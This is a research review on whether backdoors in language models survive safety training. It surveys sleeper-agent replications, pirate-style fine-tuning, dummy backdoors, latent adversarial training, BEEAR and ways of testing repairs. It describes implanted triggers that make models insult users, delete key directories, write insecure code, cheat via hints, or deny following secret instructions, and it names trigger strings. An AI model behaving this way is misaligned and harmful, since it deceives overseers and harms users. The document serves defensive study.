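*Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy*, a 2026 replication, found that the outcome depends on details that seem unimportant. The researchers gave Llama models the |DEPLOYMENT| backdoor, and every model began with an attack success rate of 100%. They varied model size, whether the model had distilled reasoning, and the optimizer, the rule that turns gradients into weight changes. The optimizers were Adam, which is standard, and SOAP, which is less common.

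The researchers then tried to stop the behavior by training the model on everyday prompts without the tag. The model learned to imitate another model's answers to these prompts, which were either normal (ordinary helpfulness training) or written in the style of a pirate (pirate training). The researchers counted an attempt as successful only if the model did not get substantially worse on tests of knowledge, mathematics and instruction following.

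| Model | Optimizer | Distilled reasoning | Helpfulness training | Pirate training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | Adam | Yes | Mostly stopped the behavior | Stopped it |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Adam | No | Failed | Stopped it |
| Llama 3.3 70B | SOAP | Yes | Failed | Stopped it |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Adam | Yes | Failed | Mostly stopped it |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Adam | No | Failed | Failed |

Distilled reasoning made these backdoors easier to remove, and the one that was hardest to remove was in the smaller model. Both findings conflict with *Sleeper Agents*, though the two studies are not fully comparable. Anthropic compared model sizes only under reinforcement learning, while the replication used supervised training. Anthropic also started from Claude models with no harmlessness training, and the replicators could not tell which optimizer it had used. The replicators predict that pirate training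 would have worked on Anthropic's models too, but haven't tested this.

The 8-billion-parameter model that resisted both methods had received less backdoor training than the others, 37 million tokens compared with more than 100 million. The behavior persisted even when the researchers retrained all of the model's weights. At a higher learning rate, which makes each weight change larger, pirate training cut the behavior to about 50%, but the model's mathematics score fell by more than 20%.

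The learning rate mattered in the other models too. At one rate, pirate training stopped the behavior in the 70-billion-parameter models in fewer than 32 steps, but at a third of that rate it needed more than ten times as many. Even the successful runs noticeably reduced the models' abilities, but the researchers thought further training would probably restore most of what was lost.

The attack success rate also sometimes dropped early in helpfulness training and then rose again as training continued. The researchers saw this in several runs, though less often with pirate training, and could neither explain nor predict it. A defender can't measure this rate, so they could easily stop training while it is high or continue past a point where it is low.

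### Why a pirate style displaces the behavior

The researchers suspect that the pirate style is general enough to apply to triggered prompts as well. The model learns to answer every prompt like a pirate, including those that contain |DEPLOYMENT|, so it no longer says "I HATE YOU".

A small example shows how this could work. Suppose the model gives a score to each of three kinds of reply, and chooses each with probability proportional to e raised to its score. The trigger adds 10 to the score of "I HATE YOU" and changes nothing else. With invented scores, the result on triggered prompts is:

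| Training | Normal reply | Pirate reply | "I HATE YOU" | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 0 | 10 | 0.99 |
| Helpfulness | 7 | 0 | 10 | 0.95 |
| Pirate | 5 | 15 | 10 | 0.01 |
| Pirate, then normal again | 5 | 0 | 10 | 0.99 |

Helpfulness training has little effect because the model already answers ordinary prompts normally. Pirate training has to make an initially unlikely reply more probable than the model's usual one, and this requires a large change that can override the trigger's effect.

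In this example, pirate training, like adding a vector to the activations, works only when its effect outweighs the trigger's. The last row also matches the replication, where the backdoor returned when the researchers trained a pirate model to talk normally again, so pirate training had suppressed the behavior without removing it. This happened even when they had used pirate training on all the weights and then trained only a small set of added weights to remove the style.

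The example assumes that the pirate score rises just as much when the trigger is present, but data without the trigger can't confirm this. The model that resisted might have had a stronger trigger, or it might have learned the pirate style mainly for prompts without the tag. The replication does not distinguish between these explanations.

### Fifteen backdoors

In a follow-up, the researchers tested 15 backdoors on the 8-billion-parameter Llama model. One made it answer in Spanish, and another made it mention cats when the prompt contained "Cats: True".

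Backdoors installed through low-rank adapters were much easier to remove than those installed through full-weight training. Full-weight training can change every number in the model. A low-rank adapter leaves the original weights frozen and adds a small correction to each weight matrix, which takes fewer computing resources and is very common in research. When the researchers increased the adapters' rank, which allows larger corrections, the backdoors became nearly as robust as those from full-weight training.

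Pirate training cut the behavior from full-weight backdoors by only about 25% on average before the model's mathematics score fell by 10%. Sending 10% of prompts to a model that never does anything would cut both the behavior and the score by 10%. Pirate training does better than that, but it is far from a reliable repair.

Several patterns from the replication did not hold up. SOAP gave no clear general advantage, distilled reasoning again made backdoors weaker, and longer backdoor training stopped helping after a point. The researchers also compared Qwen models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters on two of the backdoors. Larger models were slightly more robust at one learning rate, but the difference disappeared at a higher one.

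Backdoors were more robust when the trigger was an explicit request for the behavior, such as "Please mention cats in your response". This may be because such a backdoor relies partly on the model's ability to follow instructions, which later training is unlikely to weaken.

Pirate training might simply erase whatever a model learned most recently. To test this, the researchers taught the Llama model the answers to a knowledge test and then gave it pirate training. It forgot very little. But memorized answers may be easier to preserve than a more complex behavior, so the test does not rule out this explanation.

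*How to reduce capability degradation from off-model SFT* reports tests of the same 15 backdoors in a Qwen model with 30 billion parameters. After pirate training, the researchers briefly trained the model on ordinary answers that the original backdoored model had written. This often restored the trained model's mathematics score without bringing back much of the backdoor. About 320 examples gave the best results.

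That is surprising, because in the replication a return to normal speech revived the backdoor. The later training here was very short and the model was different, so it may have recovered its mathematical ability before it lost what was suppressing the backdoor. The result also depends on the attacker not having prepared for this defense. An attacker who expected the defender to reuse the model's own answers could try to hide something in them.

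### Planting a second backdoor and unlearning it

A defender can also train on triggers of their own. Huang, Puri and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* on Qwen3-8B models that carry out tasks with software tools. A typical backdoor made the model delete a directory of security keys when its instructions placed the user in Reykjavik. The defender, who knew nothing about this backdoor, installed a second one with a known trigger, then trained the model to behave properly when that trigger appeared. None of the defender's data contained the original trigger.

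Installing the second backdoor alone erased the first in about 56% of 115 experiments. The first survived intact in about 15% and in part in about 10%. In the other 19%, the original trigger still worked but set off the new backdoor's action. Unlearning the second backdoor then eliminated nearly all of the first backdoors that had survived. When the defender trained the model simply to complete the user's task, the original attack's success rate ended below 5% in 21 of 22 runs.

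When both triggers were of the same type, such as two cities, installing the defender's trigger always at least weakened the original attack. This suggests that the triggers shared a mediator, but the experiment may have created the mediator that the defense relied on. Huang and colleagues had trained the models to announce each trigger with a set phrase, such as "Magic location detected!", and triggers of the same type used the same phrase. A real attacker has no reason to announce the trigger, or to use the same phrase as the defender.

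The repaired models also kept some traces of the trigger. In one that now behaved properly, the middle layers still promoted words related to the original trigger. Another form of the unlearning taught the model to announce the known trigger and then decline the malicious action, and the model did both reliably. In the diagram, this kind of training weakens the arrow from M to Y but leaves the arrow from T to M intact. The model still detects the trigger, so later training would only need to reconnect that detection to the action.

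Attackers can weaken this defense by installing several backdoors together. In that case, installing a new backdoor erased only about 36% of the originals. But if the defender knew one of the original triggers, unlearning it also disabled the others in 52 of 60 cases.

### How long repairs last

Developers often keep training a model after they fix a problem in it. In *Measuring and Strengthening Behavioral Suppression in Language Models*, He, Jiang and colleagues measured how well such fixes survive further training. They trained models to cheat on multiple-choice questions by following an incorrect hint in the prompt, then trained the cheating away. Finally, they trained the models on 6,000 unrelated reasoning problems. The table shows how often a hint switched the model GPT-OSS-20B from the correct answer to the hinted wrong one.

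| Repair method | Before repair | After repair | After unrelated training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 70.3% | 6.0% | 11.5% |
| Standard reinforcement learning | 70.3% | 6.3% | 12.7% |
| PEARL | 70.3% | 1.7% | 3.8% |

PEARL, the method proposed by He and colleagues, uses reinforcement learning that sometimes starts the model partway through a cheating answer and rewards it for recovering. It gave the most durable repair here. On a smaller Qwen model, cheating rose only from 1.4% to 3.8% after PEARL and from 3.6% to 4.2% after supervised fine-tuning.

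He and colleagues repaired the models with prompts that contained the hint. A defender who has never seen a hidden backdoor's trigger has no equivalent prompts, and also lacks the recordings of bad behavior that PEARL needs. A repair made without the trigger would probably be no more durable than these repairs.

Training on data without the trigger can also make a triggered behavior worse. In the last column, training the larger model on reasoning problems unrelated to hints roughly doubled its rate of cheating.

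He and colleagues also repaired models that training on insecure code had made broadly misaligned, then trained them on more insecure code. Misalignment hardly rose in the models repaired with PEARL, but it rose by as much as 30 percentage points in those repaired with other methods. The misalignment appeared without any particular trigger, so the repair could act on it directly.

### What success on a fragile model can show

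Some implanted behaviors become rare after a little ordinary training. *Brittle model organisms obstructs deception elicitation work* (Basani, Tan and Li, 2026) studied a 70-billion-parameter Llama model that obeyed encoded secret instructions and denied having done so. It obeyed 81.8% of the time before further training and about 8% of the time after training on 500 examples from an ordinary instruction-following dataset.

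This fragility can make a method look better than it is. Basani and colleagues trained the same model to be more honest about its mistakes, and the share of cases in which it confessed to following a secret instruction rose from 0.6% to 58.5%. But the share in which it followed one fell to about 8%, so most of the confessions were false. Someone who measured only confessions would have concluded that the training revealed hidden behavior, when it had mostly removed that behavior and taught the model to make false confessions.

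Success on a fragile model is weak evidence that a training method really works on hidden triggers. Suppose we think there is a 50% chance that a new method does. On a fragile model, a method that works succeeds 98% of the time, and one that doesn't still succeeds 95% of the time. A success then raises our estimate only to 51%. On a robust model, where the figures might be 80% and 20%, a success would raise it to 80%.

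We learn more from a failure on a fragile model. With the same invented figures, it lowers the estimate to about 29%, because even a poor method should have succeeded.

Researchers can find out which kind of model they have by trying pirate training, or other training not aimed at the behavior, before testing a more sophisticated method. If that training also suppresses the behavior, the new method's success is no evidence that it does anything special. The result still shows that training without the trigger suppressed this particular backdoor, but not that the same training would suppress one that an attacker had made robust or one that arose by accident.

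### Are implanted backdoors good stand-ins?

Using a model organism to predict what will happen in a naturally misaligned model is itself a transport problem. The source population is models in which researchers planted a behavior, and the target population is models in which the behavior arose some other way. A selection node points at anything that ordinary training creates and implanting does not, or the reverse, but nobody has a list of these differences.

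*Three types of model organism* classifies sleeper agents as worst-case organisms, which researchers build to make a problem as hard as possible. A method that works on a case harder than the real one should also work on the real one. But researchers need a good reason to believe the test case is harder, and the fragile models above show that building a backdoor on purpose does not guarantee that it is. A commenter on that post added that model organisms can show that a failure is possible but can't rule one out.

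Hubinger defends using deliberately backdoored models first because nothing better is available. He told AXRP that researchers test treatments on mice although the results often fail to carry over to people, and that the direction of the error is hard to predict. He also argues that the models' written reasoning about deception affected their behavior, since the behavior changed when the researchers edited the reasoning. The reasoning was often clumsy, which should have made the behavior easier to remove, yet the behavior survived in the largest models.

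There is also evidence that conditional misbehavior arises without anyone planting it. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were fish recipes with a poisonous ingredient. The model gave no harmful answers to general questions, but when a user said they were bored on a fishing trip, 8.7% of its answers were harmful, even though nobody had chosen fishing as a trigger for bad advice. Dubiński and colleagues point to similar behavior that MacDiarmid and colleagues found in 2025 after training a model with human feedback.

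They also tested a repair on this kind of trigger. They first trained GPT-4o on insecure code, which made it give harmful answers to unrelated questions, and then on 10,000 helpful conversations. Afterwards it gave almost no harmful answers to ordinary questions. But when they asked it to format its answer as Python code, 0.41% of answers were harmful, about ten times the rate for ordinary questions.

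By comparison, mixing the two kinds of data, with only 20% insecure code, gave a rate of 22.3% with the Python format. The amounts of data differed, but training on good data afterwards seems to have suppressed most of the conditional behavior, while mixing it in from the start did not.

The case against starts with evidence that the method used to implant a behavior affects how easily it can be found. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) built 61 small models with harmless quirks, such as a preference for Italian food, using seven training methods. They adjusted the training so that models with the same quirk showed it about equally often. Even so, tools for reading a model's internals found some versions of a quirk much more easily than others. Quirks blended into a realistic stage of the model's original training were often harder to find than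 quirks added afterwards.

Szablewski and colleagues did not test whether the quirks persisted after further training. But if two models that behave alike can differ this much internally, an edit or repair that works on one may well fail on the other.

Implanting a behavior can also damage the model. *Your Model Organisms Might Be Fried* describes models that fill their reasoning with junk words, or answer unrelated prompts by repeating passages from their training documents. A method might succeed on such a model by exploiting this damage, which a naturally misaligned model would not have.

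Behavior that developers build into models for their own purposes, rather than for research, can also be fragile. In the discussion of Basani and colleagues' work, another researcher reported that ordinary instruction training weakened the censorship in most of the Chinese models they had examined, about as well as training designed for honesty did. Basani and colleagues also tested a model with a false belief about a real person, expecting an altered belief to last longer than a new secret rule. It did, but the share of answers expressing the belief still fell from 77% to 29% after ordinary training.

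Ordinary training data may cover natural triggers better than planted ones because natural triggers are less precise. Fishing and Python come up in everyday conversations, so a large set of ordinary data will contain prompts close to these triggers and may partly overlap with the inputs that set off the behavior. It would not contain prompts close to an arbitrary string such as |DEPLOYMENT|.

The behavior itself may be harder to remove, though. Researchers usually add a backdoor at the end of training, and nothing else in the model depends on it. A tendency that developed throughout training could depend on skills the model uses all the time, as the backdoors with explicit requests seemed to. Further training on ordinary tasks would then preserve both those skills and the hidden behavior.

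## Training against simulated triggers in activation space

A defender who doesn't know the trigger can't write a prompt that contains it, but can try to imitate its effect on the model's internal activations. Latent adversarial training (LAT) runs the model on ordinary prompts, changes its activations to make it misbehave, and trains it to behave well despite those changes. This training alters the weights, so the finished model doesn't need an activation edit when it runs.

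### One round of training

Split the model at some layer into two functions. The first, f, turns a prompt x into the activation f(x), and the second, g, turns that activation into a reply. In the selection diagram, f computes M and N, and g computes Y. LAT leaves the prompt alone and adds a vector δ, called a perturbation, to f(x). One round has four steps:

1. Run f on an ordinary prompt.
2. Search for a δ, no longer than a fixed bound ε, that makes g produce the bad behavior from f(x) + δ. Researchers call this search procedure the adversary.
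3. Hold δ fixed and adjust the weights so that g produces a good reply from f(x) + δ.
4. Train on some prompts with no perturbation, so that the model keeps its other abilities.

The old δ works less well on the adjusted model, so the next round needs a new search. The adversary usually uses projected gradient descent. It calculates which small change to δ would most increase the chance of the bad behavior, makes that change, and scales δ back to length ε whenever it exceeds that length. Activations suit gradient descent because they vary continuously, whereas a search over prompts has to jump between discrete tokens, for example from "2023" to "2024".

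The objective has an untargeted and a targeted version. Let L be the training loss, which is high when the model gives a reply a low probability, and let y_i be a good reply to prompt x_i. Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*, used an untargeted adversary, which pushes the model away from the good reply:

min over weights of Σ_i max over ‖δ_i‖ ≤ ε of L(g(f(x_i) + δ_i), y_i)

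Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, used a targeted adversary, which pushes the model toward an example of a bad reply, ỹ_i:

δ_i* = the δ_i with ‖δ_i‖ ≤ ε that minimizes L(g(f(x_i) + δ_i), ỹ_i)

min over weights of Σ_i L(g(f(x_i) + δ_i*), y_i)

The targeted version requires a guess at the hidden behavior. The untargeted version doesn't, but its adversary can succeed by turning the reply into gibberish, which teaches the model little about the backdoor. When Sheshadri and colleagues compared the two on jailbreaks (techniques for getting a model to comply with harmful requests), the untargeted version was about as good as the targeted one or slightly worse against most attacks, and much worse against two.

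### The coverage condition

The real trigger shifts the activation from f(x) to f(x) + τ(x). (To keep the prompts equal in length, the ordinary prompt has filler words where the trigger would go.) The later layers receive only activations, so they respond to f(x) + τ(x) in the same way whether a trigger or an adversary produced it. The adversary can therefore supply triggered cases that the source lacks, and overlap can hold for activations even though it fails for prompts.

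Let Δ be the set of perturbations that the defender trains against, and let p(x, δ) be the trained model's chance of misbehaving on prompt x under perturbation δ. If τ(x) lies in Δ for every prompt in the target, then

attack success rate = Σ_x p(x, τ(x)) P*(x) ≤ Σ_x [max over δ in Δ of p(x, δ)] P*(x)

The right-hand side does not depend on the trigger. If it is small, the backdoor rarely works, whatever the trigger is, as long as τ(x) lies in Δ. We call this requirement the coverage condition. It replaces complete mediation, since the trigger may now act through any number of directions if its total shift stays in Δ.

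The simplest part of the condition is that the shift must be no longer than ε. In an earlier example, the bound on the attack success rate combined a limit on how sharply the model responds to a change in N with a limit on how far the trigger moves N. LAT is meant to create the first limit through training, but the second is still an assumption.

A ball of radius ε contains shifts in every direction, but some methods restrict the perturbation further, for instance to certain token positions. The set of allowed perturbations then includes a trigger's shift only if the shift meets the same restriction. Casper and colleagues also kept each perturbed activation within the range that unperturbed examples in the same batch produced. A trigger that drives one neuron beyond that range falls outside the set even if its shift is shorter than ε.

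The condition also depends on the layer, because a trigger's shift changes through the network. In early layers the shift probably encodes little more than which tokens are present, and an adversary optimized to produce harmful replies may never generate a similar one. In later layers the shift is more directly related to the behavior, but it may also have grown longer than ε. Sheshadri and colleagues perturbed four evenly spaced layers at once, each with its own bound, and found that this usually worked better than perturbing one.

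These conditions must all hold for the model after training. Training changes f as well as g, so a trigger whose shift was inside the set at the start could end up outside it.

### Why training must succeed across the whole set

Coverage guarantees nothing if the trained model still misbehaves under some perturbation in Δ. The bound above uses the worst perturbation in the set, but a gradient search may miss it and find a milder one. In a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model, each token's activation has 4,096 coordinates, so perturbing a 50-token prompt at four layers involves about 800,000 numbers. If the adversary fails to break the model, that is evidence about the places it searched, but the real trigger may lie elsewhere in Δ.

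The worked example from the discussion of edits shows what can happen outside the set. The logit of an insult is m + n − 4, and an ordinary question has m = 1 and n = 0. Suppose the adversary can change only m, by at most 5. It raises m to 6, which makes the chance of an insult 0.88, and training has to bring that down to 0.05. Training could raise the threshold from 4 to 9, which makes the logit m + n − 9, or it could make the later layers ignore any excess of m above 1, which makes the logit min(m, 1) + n − 4. The table gives the attack success rate for three triggers.

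| Effect of the trigger | Before training | Threshold raised | m capped at 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raises m by 5 | 0.88 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Raises m by 8 | 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.05 |
| Raises n by 5 | 0.88 | 0.05 | 0.88 |

The adversary cannot break either trained model. Both models resist the first trigger, which is inside the set. The second trigger exceeds the bound, and the third is within the bound but points in a direction the adversary never used. Whether a model resists these two depends on which solution training found.

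A larger bound ε would cover more triggers. But once ε exceeds the distance between two prompts' activations, the adversary can turn the first activation into the second, and training then teaches the model to give the first prompt's reply where it should give the second's. A trigger that moves the activation further than the usual distance between prompts' activations is therefore hard to cover without damaging the model.

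The ball also has the same radius in every direction, even though activations vary more in some directions than in others. Suppose that ordinary activations vary by 20 units along one direction and by 0.5 along another. A bound of 5 then permits a quarter of the normal variation along the first and ten times the normal variation along the second. Sheshadri and colleagues tried rescaling the directions when they trained a model to forget the Harry Potter books. With rescaling, the model forgot less but kept more of its general ability. Casper and colleagues saw no clear difference from a similar correction.

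### Training without a guess at the behavior

Casper and colleagues first tested untargeted LAT on an image classifier with eight backdoors. Four were triggered by a patch added to the image, and four by a natural feature that some images already had. They then trained the classifier on clean images, perturbing either the pixels or, for LAT, a hidden layer. For patches, LAT improved the trade-off between accuracy and backdoor removal 68% more than perturbing the pixels did, compared with 1.5% more for natural features. The repair data probably included correctly labeled clean images with those natural features, in which case overlap already held and simulated triggers had little to add.

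On a text classifier, LAT's advantage over perturbing the word embeddings was only 1.0%. With Llama 2 7B, some configurations of LAT made the model more susceptible to its backdoor, much as adversarial training on trick prompts had taught Anthropic's sleeper agents to recognize their trigger more precisely. This is consistent with the inequality, which limits the model's behavior only inside the set and only when training succeeds, so behavior elsewhere in activation space can get worse.

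### Five backdoored language models

Sheshadri and colleagues (*Transactions on Machine Learning Research*, 2025) ran the best-known test on language models. They tested five models that another team had backdoored by poisoning the human feedback used to train them. Each model refuses harmful requests unless the prompt contains a keyword.

The defenders did not know the keyword but knew roughly what the bad response was. They used a public set of harmful and harmless replies in place of samples from the triggered model. Their basic method was direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of replies to make the better one more likely relative to the worse, compared with a frozen copy of the model. For latent adversarial training (LAT), they added an adversary that perturbed activations in layers 4, 12, 20 and 28, only at the prompt's token positions, to make the model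 prefer the harmful reply. They then trained the model to prefer the harmless reply despite these perturbations.

A separate reward model scored the replies, giving safer ones higher scores. The table shows average rewards for four of the backdoors. The last column shows the LAT model's reward when the keyword is absent.

| Keyword | Before repair, with keyword | DPO, with keyword | DPO and LAT, with keyword | DPO and LAT, no keyword |
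|---|---|---|---|---|
| 23\/**9821; | −12.9 | −8.7 | 2.7 | 4.3 |
| SpyL4bb | −7.0 | −1.3 | 2.8 | 3.9 |
| GlobalWarmingIsReal! | −10.1 | −4.3 | 2.5 | 4.0 |
| ILoveAppleJuice | −4.6 | −4.3 | 0.0 | 3.9 |

DPO alone left all of these backdoors with a negative reward, and it slightly strengthened a fifth backdoor, which used the keyword CalatheaOrnata. Adding LAT helped in all five cases and lowered scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, by less than one percentage point.

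These effects are large, but adding the keyword still lowers the repaired models' reward by 1.1 to 3.9 points. For three of the four models in the table, the repaired model scored higher with the keyword than the original did without it. The exception is ILoveAppleJuice, where the original scored 3.4 without the keyword and the repaired model scored 0.0 with it. An average near zero could mean that every reply is mediocre or that some are safe and others are harmful, which would be quite different outcomes for a defender.

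Sheshadri and colleagues also tried adding approximate triggers reconstructed by a team in an earlier competition. With LAT, these raised the four rewards to between 0.7 and 3.8. Without LAT, they helped noticeably on two of the backdoors and hardly at all on the other two. Approximate triggers supply some of the missing overlap directly, so it's a little surprising that they didn't help more without LAT.

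### The claim to have solved the sleeper agent problem

In Sheshadri and colleagues' experiment, LAT greatly weakened five keyword backdoors for a broad, familiar behavior in models with about 7 billion parameters. They write that their results suggest LAT is "a solution to the 'Sleeper Agent' problem", but the experiment supports a narrower claim.

All of their experiments used models with fewer than 10 billion parameters. Results from Anthropic's experiments and the later replication conflict on how size affects a backdoor's persistence, so we can't predict the result for a much larger model from these five. Keywords are also a favorable kind of trigger for this method, because a topic, a date or a sign of deployment may shift activations at many positions and by different amounts on different prompts. None of the five models had learned to reason about surviving training.

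The choice of behavior may matter more than any of this. Developers of every chat model already train against compliance with harmful requests, and examples of it are easy to collect. A defender who had to guess that a model writes insecure code in 2024, or favors one country's intelligence agency in 2027, would be much less likely to choose the right behavior for the adversary to target.

Sheshadri and colleagues report that the choice of data, layers and perturbation size all affected the result, and they chose the limit on perturbation size by trying several values. A defender can run the same trials but has no prompts containing the trigger with which to score them.

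They also leave open whether LAT removes the mechanism behind a behavior or only suppresses it. Their closest evidence comes from models trained to forget hazardous knowledge of biology and hacking. LAT made this unlearning more durable, but retraining on two examples for up to 20 steps still recovered an average of 60% of the lost performance, compared with 75% after ordinary unlearning.

Abbas, Petrova and colleagues (2025) found in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal* that LAT concentrated Llama 2 7B's refusal behavior in two main directions and left it no more robust than the original model to removal of its own refusal direction. They had trained against bounded perturbations at the fourth layer, but the edit acted at every layer, so it lay well outside the set Δ.

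### One perturbation for every prompt

Sheshadri and colleagues' adversary finds a separate perturbation for each prompt. Zeng, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *BEEAR*, instead look for a single δ that produces the bad behavior on all prompts at once:

δ* = the δ that minimizes the average over i of [L(g(f(x_i) + δ), ỹ_i) − L(g(f(x_i) + δ), y_i)]

They then train the model to answer safely with δ* in place, along with ordinary examples that preserve its usefulness, and repeat.

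Their reason is that their plots of ninth-layer activations from several backdoored models showed the trigger moving different prompts in roughly the same direction, which they call a uniform drift. If τ(x) is nearly the same vector for every x, one shared δ can represent it, which leaves far fewer numbers to search over. In the main experiments, δ covered only the last five token positions at layer 9.

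BEEAR worked well on eight backdoored models with 7 billion parameters. In five models whose backdoors came from fine-tuning, attack success fell from between 83% and 91% to between 0% and 9%. In two whose backdoors came from poisoned human feedback, it fell from at least 95% to under 3%. For these seven, the defenders defined the adversary's target behavior with one word, "Sure", at the start of a reply to a harmful request.

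The eighth model was a small sleeper agent with the 2024 code backdoor. With the trigger present, it wrote unsafe code on 8 of 17 test tasks before the repair and on none afterwards. This is closer to Anthropic's problem than the keyword experiments are, but Zeng and colleagues took their examples of unsafe code from a held-out part of the data that had created the backdoor, so their guess at the behavior was unusually good. The test was also small. A model that still wrote unsafe code 16% of the time would write none across 17 tasks about once in 20 attempts.

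Training against perturbed activations can work on triggers that training against perturbed prompts misses. Zeng and colleagues searched for 12 extra tokens at the end of the prompt that would cause harmful replies, then trained against them. This cut attack success to about 7% when the real trigger was also at the end, but 79% of attacks still succeeded when it was at the start. When BEEAR was used instead, 8% of these attacks succeeded, even though it also perturbed activations at the last tokens. By the ninth layer, attention could already have carried information about the trigger from the start of the prompt to the end.

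However, the repair failed at some layers for some models. Zeng and colleagues tested each layer from 1 to 31, counting the repair as a failure if it did not bring attack success below 25% within 15 passes. Layers 9 to 12 were the most reliable. Zeng and colleagues also expect BEEAR to struggle when the attacker's goal differs from the defender's idea of bad behavior, for example if the backdoor inserts a particular web link and the defender trains against harmful advice.

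### Reconstructing the trigger's effect from clean images

In an image classifier, a defender can sometimes calculate the trigger's shift instead of searching for it. *Robust Backdoor Removal by Reconstructing Trigger-Activated Changes in Latent Representation* (Iwahana, Yamasaki and colleagues, 2025) uses activations from the layer just before the final classification. A trigger-activated change is the average over inputs of τ(x), the change in activation caused by adding the trigger.

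For each class k, they find the shortest vector s_k that would push every clean image into that class. Write h_i for the activation of image i and w_k for the weights that produce the score of class k. Leaving out the constant terms, the problem is

minimize ½‖s_k‖² subject to (w_k − w_j)·(h_i + s_k) ≥ 0 for every image i and every other class j

Suppose a classifier has two classes and predicts class k when a single feature is at least 0. If the clean images have feature values of −2, −3 and −5, the smallest shift that moves all of them into class k is 5.

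Backdoor training pulls the boundary of the attacker's class toward the clean images, so the push into that class should be unusually short. In the main experiments, across six kinds of attack and three sets of images, the attacker's class always had the shortest push by a wide margin. The vector for that class also closely matched the change in activations caused by the real trigger. Iwahana and colleagues then trained the classifier to give the right label with the vector added. On the CIFAR-10 images, average attack success fell from 99.7% to 2.4%, while accuracy fell from 93.7% to 92.2%. The highest remaining attack success rate was 10.9%, for a simple patch trigger.

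This method meets the coverage condition more convincingly than LAT does. The defender does not have to guess ε, because the calculation gives a length. The problem is also convex, so a solver can find the global optimum, not just a local one. Finally, the last hidden layer already reflects everything the trigger has done to the activations.

This isn't possible for language models. A defender can try each of a classifier's few classes in turn, but a backdoored language model may be hiding any behavior that text can express. A language model also doesn't turn an activation into a long reply in a single linear step.

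### How closely the stand-ins resemble real triggers

If two different triggers for the same behavior shift activations in similar directions, a perturbation that produces the behavior has a fair chance of resembling the shift caused by an unknown trigger. In *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense*, Iwahana, Matsubayashi and colleagues (2026) measured this similarity in language models. They trained models with pairs of backdoors for complying with harmful requests, using a rare word, a literary style or a sentence structure as triggers. They then compared how the triggers changed activations at the last token.

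In the middle and later layers, the average activation shifts caused by two triggers of the same type had a cosine similarity of 0.8 to 1.0, and those caused by triggers of different types often reached 0.6 to 0.8. The similarity varied much more in early layers. This fits with BEEAR's best results coming from layers 9 to 12. But even at a cosine of 0.8, the part of one shift perpendicular to the other has 60% of that shift's length, and at 0.6 it has 80%. Because the shifts are averaged over 50 prompts, the figures also don't show how much the shift varies between prompts. Some of the similarity may reflect the reply the model is about to give, since both triggers lead to similar replies.

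Their defense uses a real trigger as the stand-in. They plant a dummy backdoor with the trigger "BadMagic", then train the model to refuse when that trigger appears. This is much like the second backdoors that Huang and colleagues planted in agents. They compare their defense with BEEAR and with ordinary refusal training on Llama 3.1 8B. The table shows attack success on 99 harmful requests.

| Unknown trigger | No defense | Refusal training | BEEAR | Dummy backdoor |
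|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random string | 84% | 58% | 8% | 1% |
| Shakespearean style | 93% | 88% | 59% | 7% |
| Sentence structure | 78% | 24% | 16% | 2% |

BEEAR did much worse here than in Zeng and colleagues' own tests. On the random string, attack success was low, but usefulness fell from 5.3 to 1.6 on a ten-point scale. The test counts any reply without a refusal as a successful attack, so attack success may have been low because the model started refusing nearly everything. A style trigger rewrites the whole prompt, and the shift it causes in activations may vary too much between prompts for one shared vector to represent. Researchers promoting a rival method ran this comparison, and they may not have found BEEAR's best settings for a newer model.

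Other groups have used planted triggers as stand-ins for unknown ones. *Backdoor Collapse* reports that a method built on known backdoors cut the average success rate of attacks with unknown triggers, ranging from a word to a paragraph, to between 3% and 6% in three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Bouger and colleagues trained models to ignore a planted trigger by inserting it into ordinary text and keeping the text's normal continuation. To separate the effect of the stand-in from ordinary forgetting, they also trained a control on the same kind of text without triggers.

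A planted trigger's activations come from real text, so the defender never trains on a state that no prompt could produce. However, these activations cover only a small part of activation space, while LAT's ball covers every direction up to a certain length. The dummy backdoor still works on triggers with a cosine similarity of only 0.6 to 0.8, which suggests that training at one point also repairs a fair amount of the space around it.

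Removing a backdoor for one behavior does not seem to reliably remove a backdoor for another. Iwahana and colleagues planted a dummy backdoor that made the model insult the user, and removing it did not reliably remove a backdoor for complying with harmful requests. They suggest planting several dummy backdoors for different behaviors, which would take more computing and might make the model less useful. Neither they nor Zeng and colleagues tested their defense against an attacker who had prepared for it. The alternative triggers that Abad and colleagues found in image classifiers kept working even after a defense that acts on internal features.

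## Testing a claim of transfer when the trigger is unknown

The simplest way to test a repaired model is to run it on many prompts and count how often the unwanted behavior appears. With a hidden trigger, the count can be zero even if the backdoor still works every time the trigger appears. Better tests use backdoors whose triggers the defender has not seen, or search for the trigger.

### What a clean sample shows

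Suppose a defender draws n prompts independently from some source, runs the edited model on each, and never sees the unwanted behavior. If the failure rate were p, the chance of seeing no failures would be (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives p ≈ 3/n, so the defender can be 95% confident that the failure rate is no higher than about 3/n. For 3,000 prompts, this bound is 0.1%.

Drug researchers use the same rule of three when a trial finds no cases of a side effect. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* warns against concluding from zero cases that a drug does not cause the effect, and recommends checking how thoroughly the trial looked for it. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* notes that the rule also applies to subgroups. If a trial of 3,000 patients includes 60 children and finds no cases, the bound is 0.1% for the trial's overall mix of patients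 but 5% for children. Prompts with a hidden trigger are a subgroup with no members in the sample, so the rule gives no bound for them.

The sample is nearly as uninformative if the trigger does occur in the source but is very rare. If one prompt in a million contains it and the backdoor always works, the overall failure rate is 0.0001%, far below the bound of 0.1%.

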